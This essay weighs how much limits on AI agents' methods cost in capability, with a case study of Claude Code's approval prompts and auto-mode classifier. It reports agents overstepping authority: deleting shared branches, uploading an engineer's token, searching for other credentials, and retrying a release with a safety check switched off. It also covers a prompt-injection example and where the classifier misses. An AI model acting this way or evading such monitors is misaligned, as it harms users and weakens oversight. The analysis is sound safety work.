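# The capability cost of limiting how AI agents may pursue their tasks

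## Limits on goals, limits on methods, and what a limit costs

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until it finishes or gives up. People use agents to write software, answer customers, analyse data and run errands on the web. An agent's mistakes can delete files or spend money, so the companies that build agents limit what they may aim at and how they may go about a permitted task. Both kinds of limit can make an agent less useful. On one view, limits on methods reduce its usefulness more than limits on goals do, because that usefulness lies mainly in its freedom to choose methods, and companies under competitive pressure will therefore loosen limits on methods first.

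### An agent at work

Suppose a woman asks an agent to get her to a wedding in York by train, before noon on Saturday, for under £80. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which an agent takes a goal, splits it into subtasks and carries them out without direct human intervention. Here the agent would look up the timetable, compare fares, check her calendar and pay for a ticket.

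The model by itself only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, supplies the tools (a web browser, a calendar, a payment card), runs the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results and enforces any limits. According to the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent differs from a workflow because it runs in a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. In a workflow, developers set the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills in each step.

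A harness can limit an agent's actions or its autonomy. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), tools define the set of actions an agent can take, while its autonomy depends on how someone configured the system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar division and treats the two as separate ways to govern agents. For example, an agent that holds a payment card but must ask before every purchase can do a lot with little autonomy, while one that runs calculations all night unsupervised has a lot of autonomy but can do little.

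### Goal limits and method limits

A goal limit is a rule about which tasks or outcomes an agent may pursue. The company behind the booking agent might forbid it to buy up tickets for resale, and then no clever choice of steps makes that task acceptable. A method limit is a rule about which tools, actions or sequences of steps an agent may use for a permitted task. The main method limits are these:

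- Removed tools. The harness withholds a tool, or it works from an allowlist, a list of tools or commands the agent may use, with everything else refused. Without the card, the booking agent can find the train but cannot pay for it.
- Fixed step orders. A rule can require one step before another (show the fare, then pay), and a fixed workflow settles the whole sequence.
- Approvals. An approval prompt is a pause in which the agent asks a person to allow an action. Some products use an action classifier instead, a second model that allows or blocks the proposed action in place of a person.
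- Sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and systems an agent can reach.
- Training on approved steps. Developers can reward a model for following steps they approve of, as well as for the right result. Nothing blocks the other routes afterwards, but the model becomes less likely to try them.

Method limits guard against several problems, including prompt injections and overeager actions. In a prompt injection, someone tries to divert the agent from the user's task by planting instructions in material it reads. For example, a ticket site might contain a hidden instruction to send the fare to a different account. An overeager action serves the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as cancelling a Saturday meeting because it clashes with the train. A safeguard can also block a harmless action or request, such as the genuine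 payment to the railway, which is called a false positive.

### Why the line blurs

A method for one goal can also be a goal with its own methods. The woman's goal is to reach York, and buying a ticket is a method for getting there, but it is also a goal that has its own methods. Some systems are designed in such layers. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes an orchestrator agent that receives a high-level objective and hands sub-goals to specialised agents. A ban on spending money is a method limit for such an orchestrator and a goal limit for an agent whose only job is to pay.

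Writers on agents also disagree about where constraints belong. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) groups goals and means under self-directedness, which covers generating both and being free from outside control. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) counts standing constraints as goals. It distinguishes these "invariant goals", which the agent must maintain all the time, from "transient goals", which lead toward a particular target. In those terms, the £80 ceiling is an invariant goal and York is a transient one.

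The distinction is still usable if we fix the level at which we define the goal, and the obvious choice is the task as the user states it. A goal limit then rules out the task however it is done, while a method limit allows the task but rules out some ways of doing it.

A limit on methods can make a task impossible. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a checker between five Qwen models and their tools, so that each proposed action had to satisfy a formal rule before it ran. In one set-up, the agents could read records but not change anything. This rule limits methods, but it also acts as a goal limit when the task consists of making a change. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, but stayed the same on the telecom tasks, which need no changes.

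### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that method limits always reduce capability more than goal limits do. One well-measured counterexample would disprove it. The weak form is only that method limits reduce capability more on open-ended tasks, where nobody can list in advance the steps that will work. Finding out why a large program crashes once a week is open-ended. Booking the train is fairly closed, since in nearly every successful run the agent looks up fares and buys a ticket.

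The abstract case for the claim is that customers pay for an agent because it finds the steps of a task. If they could write out the steps themselves, an ordinary program could run them. A goal limit rules out some tasks without affecting how the agent does the rest, whereas a method limit constrains it in every task. The people or models that write method rules also may not foresee every valid way to solve a task, as *Sapien* (2026) notes of its own rule generator. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) makes the point in economic terms, arguing that constraints shrink the space of solutions, so an agent with limited autonomy may make worse decisions.

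Many limits, however, remove nothing users want. The woman loses nothing if her booking agent cannot apply for a loan. A limit can even account for most of a system's usefulness. Jan Leike reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people on average preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those of the raw GPT-3 model, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Training had narrowed what the model would write, mostly by cutting text nobody had asked for. This shows that narrowing what a system does can preserve or increase its usefulness, but the comparison concerns text rather than actions, so it doesn't show that limits on agents usually have this effect.

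### The subset argument and its exceptions

Part of the abstract case is a piece of mathematics. Let $A$ be the set of all courses of action open to an agent on some task, let $u(a)$ be the value of what course $a$ leads to, and let $B$ be the part of $A$ that remains once a limit is in force. A perfect optimiser always takes the best course it has. Every course in $B$ is also in $A$, so

$$\max_{b \in B} u(b) \le \max_{a \in A} u(a).$$

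A limit never improves a perfect optimiser's result, and it doesn't worsen that result if it still allows the best course of action.

This supports the strong claim less than it seems to. The inequality applies to limits on goals as well as limits on methods, since removing whole tasks also leaves a subset. It shows that neither kind of limit can increase capability, but not which one reduces it more. Ranking them requires measuring how often each limit removes something valuable.

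The inequality also assumes an agent that never chooses badly. The social theorist Jon Elster (2000) examines the human version of this problem in *Ulysses Unbound*. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. In the first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster grants that more options are usually better than fewer, then studies the exceptions.

For a fallible agent, write $p_S(a)$ for the probability that it picks course $a$ when the set $S$ is open to it. Its expected result is

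$$V(S) = \sum_{a \in S} p_S(a)\,u(a).$$

Removing an option shifts its probability to the remaining options. Suppose an agent has one route that works and one tempting route that fails, and it picks the working one 70% of the time. Removing the tempting route raises its success rate from 70% to 100%, while removing the working route lowers it to zero. $V(B)$ can therefore exceed $V(A)$, so the measured cost of a limit can be negative.

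Real models show this. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested six models on 500 simple questions each, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, with and without a related tool that could not answer them. The models got 98.2% right without the tool and 63.5% with it. Needless calls to the tool explain only part of the drop. Llama 3.3 70B called it in 76.0% of trials and got 38.0% right, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called it in only 7.8% and still fell from 99.4% to 23.4%. Flash-Lite could identify an anemometer when it had no tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied to the same question that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models were unaffected, and adding one sentence of instruction recovered most of the lost answers. All six are well behind current models, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to today's agents.

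*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reviews work that found models call tools less accurately as the list of tools grows or fills with near-duplicates. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) adds that showing an agent tools that only become useful later in a task can lead it to act prematurely, though a list that is too short may leave out a tool it needs.

A second exception applies even to a perfect optimiser, if someone else is choosing too. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. *How often does taking away options help*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a driver with no steering wheel will win, because the other driver must swerve. The inequality treats $u(a)$ as fixed, but here removing an option changes what the other player does, and so changes $u(a)$. Something similar could hold for an agent that cannot send money to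 strangers, because an attacker gains nothing by planting instructions for it to do so.

### The same question, with free code or with fixed tools

*InData* (Karthikeyan, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) kept the goal the same and varied only the method. Fifteen open-source models answered 2,063 questions about data tables, once by writing Python code freely and once using only 100 vetted tools. With code, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 98.8% on easy questions, 98.4% on medium ones and 94.0% on hard ones. With tools only, it scored 97.3%, 89.2% and 69.6%. Limiting the method lowered its score by 1.5 points on the easy questions and 24.4 on the hard ones.

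That pattern fits the weak form of the claim, with some reservations. Even the hard questions were not open-ended, since each had a single checkable answer. The researchers also kept only questions that at least four of five other models could solve in code, which favours code. And most of the hard questions could still be solved under the limit. Given the correct Python solution as a hint, one or other of two models solved 85.1% of them with tools alone. So on at least 15% of the hard questions, gpt-oss-120b failed although a permitted route existed, because it did not manage the long chain of small steps. Some of the lost performance is therefore due to the model, and a better model might avoid it.

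*InData* also bears on the exception for fallible agents. The researchers reran the questions with only the tools that a known solution used. A small model, xLAM-1B, went from 11.1% to 42.8% on easy questions, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 98.3% to 92.0%. I would not rely heavily on this study alone to conclude that strong models stop benefiting from having fewer options, because Paturi and colleagues found no such trend with size. In their study, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its answers and a 20-billion-parameter model lost almost none.

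### Counting the cost

Capability cost is the usefulness lost because of a limit, whether in success rate, time, money or tasks not attempted. When the limit serves safety, researchers call this cost an alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and *pop culture alignment research and taxes* gives the same history. LessWrong's entry on the *alignment tax* describes a range from no tax, where safety doesn't reduce performance and nobody has a reason to skip it, to a maximal tax, where making the system safe leaves it useless.

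The measured capability cost of a limit reflects both the failures it causes and the failures it prevents. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, an unrestricted agent completes 80. A limit removes the only workable route on 6 of those 80 and prevents 4 of the 20 failures by keeping the agent away from a mistake, so the restricted agent completes 78.

| | Completes with the limit | Fails with the limit |
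|---|---|---|
| Completes without it | 74 | 6 |
| Fails without it | 4 | 16 |

The limited agent completes 78 tasks, so the capability cost is 2 tasks in 100. If the limit had prevented 8 failures, the capability cost would have been minus 2. A goal limit that ruled out 3 of the 80 tasks would have a higher capability cost than this method limit, so the strong claim is not true by definition.

The net loss of 2 tasks combines 6 lost and 4 gained, and the lost ones may matter more to users. The figure is also noisy. If each of those ten tasks was equally likely to be lost or gained, chance alone would shift the net result by about three tasks (the square root of ten), so a test of this size is too small to distinguish a net loss of 2 from no loss. Many published comparisons are not much larger.

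Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to recover it, so a safer model that needs twice the computing to match the old score has a tax of 100%. This works for failures that another attempt might fix, but not for the 6 tasks whose only route has gone, because no number of attempts will complete them.

In practice, limiting an agent can improve its measured performance. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turned an airline's written policy into automatic rules and tested them on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Without the rules, 66.3% of the agent's calls that changed something broke the policy. With them, 2.6% did, and the agent completed its tasks more consistently over repeated runs. It improved because the benchmark checks the final state of the records, so a forbidden change already tended to count as a failure. Sankar and colleagues also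 tested rules on this benchmark, but theirs lowered the success rate slightly, from 72.7% to 68.9% when the checker only refused a call and to 70.9% when it also told the agent which rule it had broken.

Limits can also slow an agent down, which success rates don't measure. Yudkowsky argued in *aligning adds time* (2017) that a careful project to build advanced AI would take at least 50% or two years longer than a reckless one, whichever is less. One of his reasons also applies to everyday agents. When people must review each major event, the work can go only as fast as they review it. In the example, suppose each task takes ten minutes and the limit adds two approval prompts that each wait three minutes for an answer. The unrestricted agent then completes 4.8 tasks an hour and the limited one 2.9, a drop of 39%, although the success rate has barely changed. The delay matters less if the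 agent can work on something else while it waits. Replacing the human reviewer with a model does not eliminate the delay. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a second model checks each change, it lengthened the average run by 74%, whereas their own fixed rules took microseconds per decision.

### Cost per unit of harm averted

A limit that does nothing is free. Comparing two limits by capability cost alone therefore rewards the weaker one. Suppose limit X costs 2 tasks in 100 and prevents one harmful incident, while limit Y costs 6 tasks and prevents twelve. X looks cheaper until one divides: it costs 2 tasks per incident, and Y costs half a task. With $S$ for the success rate on harmless tasks and $H$ for the rate of harm, each measured without the limit (0) and with it (1), the fair quantity is

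$$c = \frac{S_0 - S_1}{H_0 - H_1}.$$

Researchers already use this kind of ratio elsewhere. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the accuracy a model loses by the number of tool calls it saves. They find that prompts discouraging tool use reduce accuracy much more per saved call on hard tasks than on easy ones.

Yu and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of safety limits. They tested their rules and a rival system, Progent, with the same model, banking tasks and prompt injections. Progent writes new rules for each request. The table shows those results alongside two of the limits in *LEANGUARD*. All figures except the ratios are percentage points.

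| Limit | Success lost | Harm averted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules (Yu and colleagues) | 8.3 | 46.5 (successful attacks) | 0.18 |
| Progent (Yu and colleagues) | 16.7 | 40.9 (successful attacks) | 0.41 |
| Policy rules, bare refusals (Sankar and colleagues) | 3.8 | 4.1 (runs with a policy breach) | 0.93 |
| Read-only access (Sankar and colleagues) | 40.6 | 52.0 (successful direct attacks) | 0.78 |

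The fixed rules beat Progent on both counts, though there were only 16 harmless tasks and the difference in success between the two systems could be chance. In the lower half of the table, the ratio makes read-only access, which ruined most of the harmless work, look better than precise rules that lost under four points. This comparison is misleading because the units differ: one ratio counts policy breaches during ordinary work and the other counts successful attacks. The ratio can only be used to compare limits that avert the same harm on the same tasks.

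Attack figures also need adjusting for how often attacks occur, because they count only tasks in which someone has planted one. If one task in 1,000 carries an attack, the ratio of 0.18 means that about 180 harmless tasks fail for each attack stopped. A bank might accept that to protect customers' accounts, but the developer of a calendar app probably would not.

Goal limits and method limits are especially hard to compare because they usually prevent different harms. Refusing to help with fraud protects other people from the user, while an approval prompt before a payment mostly protects the user from the agent. Comparing them would require estimating how often each harm would happen without the limit and how bad a single instance would be.

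## Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs shell commands. These commands are typed instructions to the operating system and can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent used to need the user's approval by default for every file edit and shell command, so users couldn't start a large task and leave it running unattended.

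That announcement, from March 2026, introduced auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to allow most of the riskier actions. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August. By December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The change is a useful case because users' goals stayed the same while the limits on how Claude Code could pursue them changed, and Anthropic published figures on both the old and new limits.

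| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual (the old default) | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands the classifier allows; no edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto (the current default) | Whatever the user's rules or the classifier allow |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no classifier |

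### The actions worth stopping

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of overeager actions from an internal incident log. Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a codebase) from a shared server. It also uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to restructure a live database.

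The post also describes some typical cases. A user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches the cluster, picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it, although it might belong to someone else. Another agent gets a login error and searches configuration files for other credentials. A third tries to share a script for debugging by putting it on a public website. When a safety check fails before a release, a fourth agent tries again with the check switched off.

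In all of these cases, the agent was pursuing the user's goal. Limiting the agent's goals would not have helped, because nobody would forbid cancelling one's own job or releasing one's own software. The prompts were there to catch bad methods of pursuing acceptable goals. They also guarded against honest errors, such as mistaking a shared system for a test system.

### How users escaped the prompts

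Users accepted 93% of prompts when Anthropic published that post, and 97% by the time it published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users were approving prompts by reflex, a habit it calls approval fatigue. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed commands were harmless.

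Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% who allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, with the checks off.

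Researchers outside Anthropic found similar behaviour. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Only 47.7% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee said prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

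Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. General carelessness doesn't explain these approvals, because the developers did check the agent's work, though they checked the finished code more closely than the commands that produced it. Some harms never show up in the code, for example when a command deletes data or exposes a password.

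### From a proposed action to a decision

Auto mode is still a method limit, and for the quarter of sessions that ran without checks it is a tighter one. An action passes through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code compares the action with the user's own rules. A deny rule stops it, an ask rule brings up a prompt and an allow rule normally lets it run. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as permission to run any shell command, because the most damaging commands would otherwise skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, stay in force.
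2. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder. Users can inspect and undo those edits later. A few protected files are exceptions.
3. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. It first acts as a fast filter, answering only yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
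4. If the filter objects, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before it answers. This slower check decides.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic left out so that they could not lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic's engineers added the explanations and the results of the agent's actions, the classifier caught fewer overeager actions. When they instead removed the user's messages, it caught more of these actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

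The slower check is meant to make the product less annoying, but it lowers safety somewhat. In Anthropic's March tests, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. With the slower check added, the system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of overeager ones.

After a block, the session continues. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its action, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. It usually finds one or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return until the user approves an action. Unattended runs have no user to prompt. In March, such runs stopped at that point, but Anthropic later changed this so that the action stays blocked and the agent continues with the rest of the task.

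Continuing after a refusal is convenient when the refusal was a mistake, but it can also go against what the user meant. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex, another coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The person couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The researchers recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. An agent can't tell from a simple "no" whether the user means "don't open my passwords file" or "don't do anything that needs my password."

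### The friction in 200 actions

In manual mode, a session with 200 harmless actions that each need a decision would produce 200 prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people spent 142 seconds deciding on 18 simulated actions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, 200 prompts would take roughly 26 minutes. Developers who click by reflex take less time, but the agent also waits whenever they are away from the keyboard.

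In auto mode with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the expected number of wrongful blocks is

$$200 \times 0.004 = 0.8,$$

and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.996^{200}$, or about 55%. So nearly half of such sessions have no wrongful block at all, and in the rest the usual cost is a retry. If the errors were independent, three in a row would happen in roughly one session in 80,000. Each check also takes a little time and computing, which Anthropic stopped charging for on most subscription plans in August.

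However, the errors are correlated. By default, the classifier treats only the project folder and the servers already linked to it as trusted. Anthropic warns that it will therefore block uploads to a company's other code repositories or storage until someone lists them as trusted. An agent whose task involves one of those places could be blocked three times within a minute.

The 0.4% also comes from Anthropic's own employees, whose work the designers knew well. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a later version blocked about 12% of authorised actions in simulated banking and office-messaging tasks. At that rate, 200 authorised actions would produce 24 wrongful blocks, enough to bring the prompts back. The rate in everyday coding is probably much closer to Anthropic's figure, since the payroll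 software company Gusto found blocks of any kind, rightful or wrongful, in only about 10% of its sessions.

Manual mode ruled out very few methods, since users rejected only 3% of the actions put to them. Nearly all the burden of the limit came from waiting for approval and from the attention that approval took. This matters for the claim that limits on methods are the more burdensome kind, because the burden here came from having a person enforce the limit. Most of it went away when Anthropic gave the same job to a model.

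### People against the classifier

Lower friction is an improvement only if the classifier doesn't let more harm through. Anthropic says that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. But Anthropic was evaluating its own product, in a post justifying its decision to change the default, and it chose which results to publish. Outside firms ran some of the tests, but Anthropic hired them.

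The largest test was an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor gave coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor swapped the text of one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of disagreements, from which the full breakdown follows:

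| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding human reviewers to the classifier would therefore have caught only six more commands. If people did as badly in real work, and a quarter of sessions had no checks, the old arrangement would have stopped about one in ten dangerous commands.

Fatigue explains only part of this. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so even fresh testers approved about five out of six. They may have been less careful because they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Many may also not have understood the commands.

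The comparison favours the classifier in two ways. The commands were clearly dangerous, which is the easiest kind for a model to recognise. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 participants from outside the software industry spent a simulated day with an assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. They had only 18 prompts to review, all in plain words, and no other work to do. The overreach was also milder than a dangerous command, so the percentages are not directly comparable. They suggest, though, that a person's catch rate depends heavily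 on how many prompts there are and how clearly they are written.

A second group in the same experiment saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged for review, which included all seven overreaching ones. Participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions. Some of those approvals look like real preferences rather than failures of review. For example, most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight, though nobody had asked it to.

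Fewer prompts might make human review safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that asking about more actions can let more harm through. The paper did not study people, but the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with its finding.

### Misses in real work

The March tests used 52 real overeager actions, which are harder to judge than a planted command. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic had collected the actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company, the classifier missed 5.7%. Anthropic said these misses made auto mode "arguably a regression"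 for a user who already checks every action carefully.

Anthropic examined sessions of ordinary use from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that allowed this use of their data. It had a model grade the harm in each session. The model identified a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

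Those figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind of session gets flagged. If its systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have had equal rates of serious harm. Users also chose their mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, as the adopters Anthropic profiles do. On the other hand, auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, and so more chances to go wrong, which makes their lower figure more impressive. The comparison is evidence in favour of auto mode, but much weaker evidence than the experiment.

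Auto mode made little difference in a test of prompt injections because the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. The testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. With the checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%. The classifier did worse when Apollo Research planted artificial attacks in records of coding sessions. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

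### When nobody has stated the scope

The worst results come from independent researchers. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested auto mode soon after its launch with a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests, such as deleting old files for a range of tickets without specifying whose files. Yang and colleagues ran 128 of these tasks on a newer version of Claude Code. The classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference that could easily be chance.

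Most of these failures came from missing information rather than bad judgment. Yang and colleagues tested three products and collected 143 out-of-scope actions, of which 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the answer key allowed the agent to delete only Alex's files, but nobody had told the agent or the classifier. Similarly, Anthropic found that in most of the misses it reviewed, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

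Yang and colleagues then added a scope statement to each request, naming the owner, environment and software component concerned. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false positive rate from 42% to 2%. The 67% differs from the earlier 54% because they reran the classifier, which did not always repeat its decisions. When the agent redid the tasks from the start with the scope stated, it proposed no out-of-scope actions, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

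This is the largest gain in usefulness in the Claude Code evidence, and it came from narrowing the goal. The added sentence defined which files the task covered and left the agent free to choose its commands. When the goal was vague, the limit on methods made the agent less useful, because the classifier had to infer the user's intent and blocked good actions along with bad ones.

The gain is an upper bound, since the researchers wrote the statements from the answer key. A real user would have to think of the right restriction beforehand, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how much effort that takes. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that stating the scope can also make an agent's test results look too good. Claude Code took no overeager actions when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but took them in 17.1% of matched scenarios when the researchers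 removed that text. An agent may therefore follow stated limits but still be poor at inferring limits that the prompt leaves out.

A better model does not easily make up for an unclear request. When Yang and colleagues sent the original requests to Claude Opus 5.5 instead of the usual classifier model, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. But Opus 5.5 declined to answer at the slower check every time, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. False positives on another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

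### Why users reject plans more often than actions

Users reject 3% of single actions but 39% of plans. In plan mode, Claude studies the code and writes a proposal, and it cannot edit anything until the user accepts the proposal. The gap may mean that people want to control an agent's aims and general approach but are content to let it choose the steps. That would fit the view that users value an agent's freedom to choose its methods.

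One problem with this reading is that a plan is mostly about methods. The user has already supplied the goal, and the plan sets out which files Claude intends to change and how. A user who rejects the plan is often controlling many methods at once.

Even a user with no preference for plans would reject them more often, because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user dislikes 3% of steps, wherever they appear, and rejects any plan that contains one. The user will then reject

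$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 39\%$$

of plans with 16 steps. Real objections are not independent like this, but the example shows that the whole gap could arise from the length of plans.

Rejecting a plan is also closer to sending back a draft than to refusing permission. In plan mode, the option is labelled "No, keep planning", and the user tells Claude what to change. One plan may go through several rounds. Anthropic's figures do not separate rejections of a plan's aim from minor requests, such as renaming a file.

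*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans come with rich explanations, whereas most approval prompts show one raw command on a single line. A plan also appears only once, when the user expects to think about the task, and mostly to people who chose to plan. Dozens of approval prompts appear while the user is trying to do something else.

People's stated wishes don't fit a simple preference for aims over steps either. In Yan's experiment, a third group could choose a rule beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to decide at each of those steps. Although they had wanted this say, they made little use of it and approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 22.4% of practitioners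 said they refuse blanket permission and prefer a request every time. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but also when it chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked.

The 39% is good evidence that people engage with plans, and therefore that a plan is a better place than a command line to ask for their judgment. It doesn't show whether they care less about individual steps. An experiment could test this by showing some users an objectionable step inside a plan and others the same step as a single prompt, described equally clearly in both cases.

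### A quarter more pull requests

Anthropic says that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to review and merge. If auto mode caused the whole difference, the previous arrangement had been reducing these users' output by a fifth, a very large loss for a method limit to cause.

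Auto mode probably didn't cause the whole difference. It was optional when Anthropic collected the figure, and people who already had a lot of work to hand over had the most to gain from it. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it compared adopters with their own earlier output or with colleagues who had not switched. Some adopters had previously run Claude Code without any checks, so for them auto mode added a limit.

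*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional piece for Anthropic, shows how unusual an adopter can be. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had started building his own version before auto mode existed, using a small model that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. He often runs three or four sessions at once. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. He would probably have found a way to produce more pull requests even without auto mode.

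Zhou and the other customers also chose to keep some limits on how the agent works. Zhou goes back to approving actions himself when Claude reviews colleagues' code. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when an agent touches live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, at the healthcare company Garner Health, set auto mode to never approve messages to other people. All three accepted slower work where a mistake would affect someone else or be hard to undo.

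Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This increase follows directly from removing interruptions, and it doesn't measure how much useful work Claude does in the longer stretches.

Pull requests come closer to measuring useful work, but they vary widely in size and value. An agent can split one change into three, and a developer who submits more pull requests gives colleagues more to review. Salerno and colleagues review research that found pull requests written partly by AI were merged faster and received fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone. That could mean the changes were simpler or better, or that reviewers approved them with as little thought as they gave to approval prompts.

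## Task-specific rules on tool calls

Claude Code's classifier judges actions one at a time, and it did badly when a request left the scope unclear. A harness could instead enforce an allowlist, but for a general-purpose agent the list would have to change with the task. A permanent list that lets the agent send money when the user asks for a refund would also let it steal money when the user asks only for a summary of their inbox, and a list that prevents the theft would also block the refund.

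In 2026, a team led by Google researchers presented *Sapien*, a system in which a model writes new rules for every request and the harness checks each tool call against them. The rules limit only the agent's methods. If a user asks for a scam email, Sapien writes a policy that permits one and leaves refusal to other safeguards. Its results therefore show how much capability an agent loses from tight limits on methods alone.

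### From a request to a policy

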